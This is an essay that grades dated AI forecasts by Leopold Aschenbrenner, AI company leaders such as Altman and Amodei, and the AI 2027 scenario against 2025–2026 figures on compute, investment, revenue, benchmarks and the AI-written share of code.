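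Training compute also kept to the trend. Huge data centres didn't guarantee this, since companies also need chips to serve their customers. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, close to the 29 times implied by growth of half an order of magnitude a year from August 2022.

The next step in Aschenbrenner's table is 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater sites to have about 5 million H100-equivalents each when finished.

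Situational Awareness underestimated investment in AI. It forecast about $150 billion worldwide in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Those plans total about $500 billion, without counting Microsoft, Oracle, xAI or any company in China. Stock Alarm, a company that sells trading alerts, puts the big cloud companies' spending above $600 billion. Some of that money goes to things other than AI, but probably not enough to bring the world total down to $500 billion.

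Nvidia's sales confirm that spending was already ahead of Aschenbrenner's line in 2025. The investor's essay *AI's $1.5T Question* estimates all spending on AI data centres by doubling Nvidia's data-centre revenue, a common shortcut. That revenue was about $194 billion in the year to January 2026, which implies total spending of nearly $390 billion, compared with $300 billion on Aschenbrenner's line.

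Aschenbrenner's best forecast was about Nvidia. In a footnote he wrote that it was "pretty obvious" the company would have over $200 billion of revenue in 2025, when by his account most analysts expected $120–130 billion. Its revenue was $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Few claims in the essay have such a clear baseline for comparison.

He also expected investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. That isn't due yet, but companies have made very large spending commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030.

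Electricity is harder to check. Aschenbrenner's table has AI using 5% of US electricity production in 2026, but a footnote explains that this is AI's consumption worldwide, set against American output for scale. The US Department of Energy estimates that all American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. According to S&P Global figures in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, their demand for grid power grew by 22% in 2025. If it grew that fast in each of the three years after 2023:

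- All American data centres in 2026: 176 × 1.22³ ≈ 320 terawatt-hours, or 7.5% of US production
- Increase since 2023: about 144 terawatt-hours, or 3.4%

Most of the increase is probably AI. Adding the AI that was already running in 2023, and everything outside the US, brings the total to around 5%. The forecast looks about right, but the 5% is a rough estimate, and nobody has measured the total directly.

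Aschenbrenner thought power would limit the industry more than chips would, and that natural gas would solve the problem. Companies have turned to gas. Meta, for instance, ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion. But he wrote that efficient gas plants take about two years to build, and by 2026 the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years. On chips, he named high-bandwidth memory as an early bottleneck, and memory was in short supply in 2026.

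### The $100 billion forecast

People have argued more about Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast than about any of his other numbers, partly because they disagree about what it was. He asked when "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would "hit a $100B revenue run rate" (annualised revenue) "from AI". Extrapolating "very naively", he answered mid-2026.

In the main passage, the $100 billion forecast is for a single company. Aschenbrenner compared it with the $100–300 billion that each big tech company was already earning, and his example was an AI add-on for Microsoft Office. If a third of Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month, Microsoft would earn about $140 billion a year. The forecast could also be read as a total for the industry, because the chapter's summary refers to "companies like Google or Microsoft" and a later passage to "$100B+ annual revenues for big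 tech companies", both in the plural.

No company had reached $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by mid-2026. Anthropic came closest, with annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A big technology company is unlikely to have earned more from AI without anyone noticing. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the entire generative AI industry in June. Subtracting OpenAI and Anthropic leaves less than $100 billion for all other companies combined.

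The miss came mostly from rounding. Aschenbrenner started from OpenAI's annualised revenue of $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed that it would double every six months. That gives $8 billion a year later, which he rounded up to $10 billion. Three more doublings give $80 billion in mid-2026, which he rounded up to $100 billion. Without the rounding, his trend reaches $100 billion in December 2026. It also fits the leading company surprisingly well:

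| Annualised revenue, billions of dollars | Unrounded trend | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Start of 2026 | 27 | 21 | 9 |
| End of July 2026 | 60 | Over 40 | 65 |
| End of October 2026 | 85 | About 50 | 81 |

The fit is partly luck, because a different company leads at the end. OpenAI's growth has stalled, and its revenue ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic grew ninefold in 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing as it did between July and October, it will pass $100 billion around the end of January 2027, about seven months later than forecast.

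Anthropic's annualised revenue figures are consistent with its accounts, though such figures can overstate a company's revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualised. The comparison with OpenAI is less fair, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

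In March 2026 a reviewer, who had an AI model do most of the analysis, called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss", since the most generous figure for any company was then $60 billion. A commenter reasonably objected that it wasn't even April. Revenue that doubles every six months grows from $60 billion to $100 billion in less than four and a half months, so even on the reviewer's figure, revenue was only a month or two behind the forecast. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. Around the middle of the year, another reviewer used a figure of about $20 billion for Anthropic that was already months out of date.

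The early verdict turned out to be correct for a single company, but it made a delay of some months look like a failure of the whole forecast. When growth is this fast, it is better to measure how late a forecast is than what fraction of its target has been reached, and to wait until the target date has passed before judging it. Graders also need to decide first which companies the forecast covers, because it was too fast for one company, almost exactly right for the two leading AI companies combined, and too slow for the industry.

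Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was closer than most people's, even when read as a forecast for a single company. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. The two companies passed that figure about five months early.

Aschenbrenner was wrong about where the money would come from. The Office add-on he expected to bring in revenue played little part in the faster revenue growth of 2026. You and Bye link that growth to coding agents, which became much more useful around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. But Aschenbrenner had also predicted that revenue might jump once AI could work like a new colleague, because companies would no longer have to rebuild their procedures around it. The sudden growth in coding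 revenue looks like an early case of this.

### What AI can do

Aschenbrenner tied few of his capability forecasts to a specific test. In one, he predicted that models would master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within "the next generation or two". At the time, the best model scored about 60%, while experts scored about 80% in their own fields. By May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3%, leaving little room for the test to measure further improvement.

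*Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. This is too vague to grade, partly because "many" makes it almost impossible to refute. By 2025, AI had clearly outpaced many graduates on exams, but less clearly in jobs.

*Situational Awareness* more boldly predicted that AI would beat people with PhDs at "raw problem-solving" by about 2026, and in mathematics AI has gone well past that. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd, who follows these forecasts closely and had been more optimistic than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous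 open problems.

Situational Awareness's central forecast is that AI will be able to do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027. It also forecasts agents that can work alone for weeks by then, and neither deadline has passed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. At an 80% success rate, the best models had reached three hours by April 2026, and Todd thought they were on track for six hours by the end of the year. The horizon would then have to double about every three months during 2027 to reach two working weeks, or 80 hours. It is longer at a 50% success rate, but that rate is too low for this forecast, because a company wouldn't leave an employee to work alone for two weeks if half the projects failed.

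### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute for leading models keeps growing by half an OOM a year | Right |
| Compute | The largest cluster of 2026 has about a million H100-equivalents and uses a gigawatt | Right |
| Compute | The world invests about $500 billion in AI in 2026 | Too slow |
| Compute | Nvidia's revenue passes $200 billion in 2025 | Right |
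| Compute | AI worldwide uses as much power in 2026 as 5% of US production | Right |
| Compute | Companies can build efficient gas plants in about two years | Too fast |
| Compute | Investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, and a $1 trillion cluster by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Capability | GPQA falls within a generation or two | Right |
| Capability | Letting models think for longer brings a large jump in ability | Right |
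| Capability | AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Too vague to grade |
| Capability | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2026 | Right |
| Capability | AI does all the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Capability | Agents work alone for weeks and start to automate office jobs by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| Economy | OpenAI has annualised revenue of $10 billion by early 2025 | Too fast |
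| Economy | One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Too fast |

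## Dated forecasts by AI companies and their leaders, 2021 to 2026

Aschenbrenner made his forecasts after leaving OpenAI. The people who run AI companies see new models months before the public does, and they partly decide what to build next. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, because investors listen to their forecasts. The exact wording matters because most of these forecasts are a sentence or two in an essay or interview, and other people tend to drop the hedges when they repeat the forecasts.

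### Altman's essays

In March 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay about how governments should share the wealth that AI would create. He wrote that within five years "computer programs that can think" would "read legal documents and give medical advice". By March 2026, law firms were using language models to review contracts, and OpenAI had reported that more than 200 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about their health.

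Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed AI forecasts, still marks Altman's forecast as incorrect because no AI does either job to a professional standard without human oversight, a condition Altman didn't set. The archive also objects that AI doesn't do assembly-line work, but he allowed a decade for that. The forecast was right, though not very bold, since GPT-3 could already produce fluent but unreliable advice on both subjects.

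Altman made a more ambitious forecast in his January 2025 essay "Reflections", writing that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. Agents did start doing paid work in 2025, mostly in programming, but they affected companies less than he suggested. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match, because colleagues still had to check the code. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Altman's forecast was too fast, although "might" made it a weak claim.

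He did better in June 2025 with "The Gentle Singularity", which said that 2026 would probably bring "the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". AI's mathematical results in 2026, above all OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem that September, proved him right. Few people expected anything like it. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was an exception, having forecast world-class AI mathematicians within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

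OpenAI's expectations were lower. In November 2025 the company wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 (*2025 in AI predictions*). In an interview that year, Altman said he hoped for "small but important" discoveries in 2026 and for AI that cures diseases by about 2030 (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Could Cure Diseases* (2025)). In mathematics, at least, progress came about two years sooner than the company forecast.

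### OpenAI's goals for alignment and research

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. Alignment means getting AI to follow human intentions and values. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. But both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

The deadline is July 2027, and OpenAI doesn't sound close to meeting it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI that designs its own successors. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He added that reading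 the reasoning a model writes out while it works, one of the main ways of checking it, was becoming less reliable. OpenAI had said in 2023 that success wasn't guaranteed, so the deadline was always more of a target than a forecast.

OpenAI met a more modest target. In October 2025 Altman announced two goals. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* describes them as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the intern, which it defined as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

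Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result itself. However, OpenAI didn't invent the definition at the last moment. In March, Heaven (2026) had already described the intern in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* as handling tasks that would take a person a few days.

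The evidence is less clear than the announcement. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents together ran for 3.1 working days for each day a human researcher worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The company also reported that agents were succeeding at harder tasks than in January, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. Planning research was only a tiny part of the agents' work.

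OpenAI's forecast seems right, since human interns also need help and the company never claimed that its AI intern would choose its own projects. However, outsiders can't independently check the company's claims about the longest tasks.

### The claim about 90% of code

The most disputed forecast came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in March 2025. Asked about jobs, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. The transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he also expected programmers to keep deciding what to build, how the parts should fit together and whether a design was secure.

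Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His audience would probably have thought he meant programmers in general. The most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopts it. Redwood, an AI safety group, examined the claim in autumn 2025, after Amodei had said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

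The answer also depends on what counts as code. Redwood estimated that Claude was writing about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count includes every useful script, even short ones that programmers run once and throw away.

These are the main figures since then, alongside those for other companies:

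| Period | Whose code | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Merged code, as estimated by Redwood |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% across teams | Code written with help from Claude Code |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
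| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code attributed to Claude |
| 2025 | People in a Sonar survey | 42% | Their own estimates, including code that AI only "significantly assisted" |
| 2026 | Developers in a JetBrains survey | 47% | New code |

The figure for May comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its own 80% conservative, partly because ordinary software, rather than a person or an AI, generates some of the merged code. If 10 of every 100 merged lines were generated this way and Claude wrote 81, its share of the rest would be 81 ÷ 90, or 90%.

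Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic, or very nearly, by about May 2026, 14 months after he made it. He had allowed six months at most, and Redwood had guessed that it would take 9 to 15. The January figure in Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* doesn't show that the forecast came true earlier, because it is for code written with an AI's assistance, which the AI didn't necessarily write.

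The forecast of "essentially all" code was also too fast. By January 2026 it was true of some individuals at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of either company as a whole. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as saying he had submitted 49 code changes in two days, all written entirely by Claude. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who had likewise stopped writing code.

The AI-generated share of Google's new code was still 75% in April, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). For the industry as a whole, the claim was false at the deadline and still false in autumn 2026. The JetBrains survey, reported in Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026), put the share at just under half. Respondents to the Sonar survey expected to reach only 65% in 2027. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated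 75% of Its New Code* (2026) rightly warns against averaging such numbers, since they cover different people and count different things, but none is near 90%.

Several graders have marked the forecast false, including AI Forecast Ledger and *2025 in AI predictions*. Palazzolo and Drew's *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out* gives much the same verdict in its title. They were right that the forecast missed its deadline. But someone who concluded in late 2025 that AI wouldn't be writing most of the code at leading companies would have been wrong within months. Also in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would need 12 to 18 months to write just "most of the code" for some of Meta's AI projects, while Anthropic had reached about half in seven months.

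Redwood was more worried that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted his forecast was wrong than that he had been too optimistic, because Anthropic asks the public to trust what it reports about its models' abilities and dangers.

### What 90% means for productivity

When AI writes 90% of a programmer's code, the programmer's productivity rises less than tenfold. If an engineer spends half the week writing code, and AI does 90% of that part without taking any of the engineer's time, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the engineer works about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood also guessed that the actual gain would be less than twofold, but because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. One reader doubted this, arguing that a well-run company wouldn't merge bad code, so a 90% share of merged code should mean at least a fourfold gain.

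Later figures fall on both sides. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median guess was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thought this was somewhat high too. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the code is as good as before and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In August, Anthropic wrote that its AI research as a whole was significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

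### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do on a computer, and works alone for days or weeks at a time. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

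Anthropic later stated the forecast more firmly. In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 the company cited that essay in a submission to the White House and wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That same month Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in his own range of two, three or perhaps four years, which extended to 2029.

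Since Anthropic hadn't said what should happen along the way, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked it out in November 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* starts from powerful AI in March 2027 and works backwards:

| Date | What AI should be able to do | How much faster research engineers should work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
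| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Do all research engineering | Far beyond human speed |

Greenblatt gave this schedule about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress much faster than the existing trend. If that trend continued, the time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026.

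Progress was faster than the trend but slower than the schedule. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, about eight months ahead of the trend. Greenblatt reckoned that real tasks inside an AI company are harder than METR's and so halved the figure, which leaves at least eight hours, or one working day. Anthropic was therefore about a month behind schedule in spring. It then needed a tenfold rise in the time horizon by June to meet the schedule, and there is no sign that one came. In August the company didn't think AI had doubled the speed of its research, and in September it reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

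AI already meets part of the definition, since it has proved unsolved theorems, one of Amodei's examples. It would have to meet the rest within a few months for the forecast to come true. Greenblatt suggested that everyone should agree the forecast had failed if AI still couldn't run AI research by itself in July 2027.

Amodei has softened the date without withdrawing it. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he stood by it, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off" (Versolexis, 2026). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there" (Patel). Two years after early 2027 would be early 2029, which is within the range he gave in 2025 but later than the date Anthropic gave the White House. He also made a new forecast at Davos, that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work from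 start to finish in six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

### Biological weapons and office jobs

Amodei has also made forecasts about harm. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already help with some steps of making a biological weapon. He said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years it would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large attacks. That period ended in July 2026.

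The best direct test covers only the first two years. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without access. Very few people in either group completed them, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models of 2026 are also much more capable than those tested.

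Anthropic has treated its models as more dangerous than the trial suggests. In March 2025 Amodei said they might that year reach the company's third safety level, at which a model could let an unskilled person do things that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. Anthropic introduced the matching safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached that level. By late 2026 it was treating its models as able to help with known weapons, but not as having crossed its higher threshold for help with new ones. These decisions were precautions, not measurements. Because "substantial risk" was never defined, Amodei's 2023 warning could be judged right based on these precautions or wrong based on the trial.

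His forecast with the widest window is about jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The one-year mark has passed with no such loss. Todd finds no large effect on employment so far, and in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, employment changed less than productivity did.

This is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, which isn't due until May 2030. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would make programmers more productive as long as a few parts of the job still needed a person, and that job losses would come once AI could do those parts too. On that account, employment could look healthy until shortly before it fell, so figures from earlier years are little help in judging the forecast.

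### Google DeepMind and Elon Musk

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the likely date of human-level AI at about 2028 since at least 2011. In 2025 he said this meant a 50% chance within three years. Hardly anyone else in the field has kept the same date for so long. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, but he defines AGI more strictly than most. It would have to come up with something like relativity from what Einstein knew, or pose a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. Solving a problem that people have already posed, as AI did repeatedly in 2026, wouldn't meet his definition.

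Elon Musk has instead moved his dates. In March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". *2025 in AI predictions* calls this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI is better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but still needs regular help with a day's work in a research lab.

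### Hype, or a short delay?

Todd compared AI company leaders' forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who had assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

The forecasts with a measurable delay fit his rule about as well as one could hope, as long as they concern the leaders' own companies:

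| Forecast | Months promised | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: research intern | 11 | 11 |
| Altman: novel insights | 7–19 | 15 at most |
| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic | 3–6 | About 14 |
| Amodei: 90% of code, everywhere | 3–6 | Over 20, and still far off |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 9–21 | Over 32 |

AI company leaders know what their own researchers are about to finish, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly banks and hospitals will change how they write software. That would explain why the same forecast about code came true eight months late in one place and is still false in most others.

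The rule is also generous, because tripling the length of almost any long forecast makes it impossible to refute for years. Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that powerful AI would arrive in about 24 months, and the rule extends that to March 2031. Todd stated the rule for promises of about six months, and there is little reason yet to trust it beyond a year or two.

Most of the leaders' errors overestimated AI progress, as they would if the leaders were simply talking up their products. But in one case OpenAI underestimated it, expecting "very small discoveries" in a year when its own model solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Forecasters with nothing to sell did no better: Todd found that superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. Graders also tend to pick the boldest claims. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions and counts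 a prediction that comes true late as a failure. By those rules, all three of the company leaders' forecasts that it has settled are misses.

Leaders' statements after a deadline better support the suspicion of hype. Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true" when it wasn't, Musk replaced one missed date with another, and OpenAI assessed its own performance. Redwood argues that Anthropic has an incentive both to exaggerate progress and to claim that its predictions were basically right. An outsider can reasonably treat a leader's date as the earliest plausible one, and should wait for a published measurement before believing it has been met.

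### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Made | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Altman: AI reads legal documents and gives medical advice | March 2021 | March 2026 | Right |
| Capability | Altman: AI does assembly-line work | March 2021 | March 2031 | Not yet due |
| Capability | OpenAI: the core problems of superintelligence alignment are solved | July 2023 | July 2027 | Not yet due |
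| Capability | Musk: AI is smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Too fast |
| Capability | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Too fast |
| Capability | Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Too fast |
| Capability | Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Capability | Altman: AI produces novel insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Right |
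| Capability | Musk: AI is smarter than any human at anything | 2025 | End of 2026 | Too fast |
| Capability | Hassabis: AGI in three to five years | 2025 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Capability | Legg: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | By 2011 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Capability | Altman: an AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Right |
| Capability | Altman: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
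| Capability | OpenAI: AI makes very small discoveries in 2026, significant ones from 2028 | November 2025 | End of 2026 | Too slow |
| Capability | Amodei: AI does most or all of software engineering | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Economy | Altman: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too fast |
| Economy | Amodei: AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs | May 2025 | May 2030 | Not yet due |
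| Politics | Amodei: a substantial risk that AI enables large biological attacks | July 2023 | July 2026 | Too vague to grade |
| Politics | Amodei: Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |

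## AI 2027: how far reality has kept up with the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a continuous story, with figures for computing, revenue and AI ability along the way, whereas the heads of AI companies usually forecast the same years in a sentence or two. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it one period at a time, as he had written his 2021 story, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publishing on 3 April 2025.

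### The story up to the end of 2026

The leading AI company in the story is a fictional one called OpenBrain, and its rivals are three to nine months behind.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI personal assistants appear, but they blunder and few people use them. Coding agents start to save programmers hours of work. |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The company is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸, and its next model, Agent-1, is very good at helping with AI research. |
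| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. The company releases Agent-1. |
| Mid-2026 | China's government commits itself to the race. |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. AI takes some jobs and creates others, and the stock market rises 30% over the year. |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 makes algorithmic progress three times as fast. |

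During the rest of 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were much less confident in this part. Their forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, but the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development.

AI 2027 depicts faster progress than Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected in their median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten explained when the scenario came out that they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication and his co-authors' medians were later. Scott Alexander suggested there that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast. A co-author gave the same percentile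 in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*. The website originally mentioned the later medians only in a footnote, and the authors added a clearer note in November 2025.

A scenario built from the most likely next steps will usually move too fast, even if each step is well judged. Suppose there are twelve steps, and each will most likely take two months, but a few will drag on and raise the average to three. The scenario then lasts 24 months while the real events take about 36, so reality runs at roughly two thirds of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo's team didn't strictly write AI 2027 this way.

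### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier (real speed divided by the story's speed) can also convert the story's dates into real ones, by dividing the number of months from publication to an event by the multiplier. Agent-2 appears 21 months after publication, so at a multiplier of 0.75 its real equivalent would take 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months. In the story, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication.

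| Multiplier | Equivalent of January 2027 | Equivalent of the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23 months: March 2027 | 37 months: spring 2028 |
| 0.75 | 28 months: August 2027 | 44 months: December 2028 |
| 0.65 | 32 months: December 2027 | 51 months: mid-2029 |
| 0.6 | 35 months: March 2028 | 55 months: November 2029 |

These dates assume the multiplier stays the same, which it may not. The AI Futures Project expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would lower the multiplier, though AI that helps with research could raise it. The scenario's speed-up also depends on AI reaching particular abilities, so a delay in reaching them would delay everything that follows.

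Company valuations show how the multiplier works for a single measure. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 was published. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication. The AI Futures Project scored this as 44% of the scenario's pace.

### The first grading, February 2026

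Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's claims about 2025 in February 2026, using data up to the end of the year. The overall pace was about 65%, but the individual measures varied widely:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | The path in the authors' April 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace, or 0.66 on another version of the path |
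| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI R&D uplift | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |

One of the clearest misses was on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, up from 72% at the time of the forecast. Companies didn't report scores above 85% until about 10 to 12 months after the scenario's date. Respondents to a separate survey also expected faster progress, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%.

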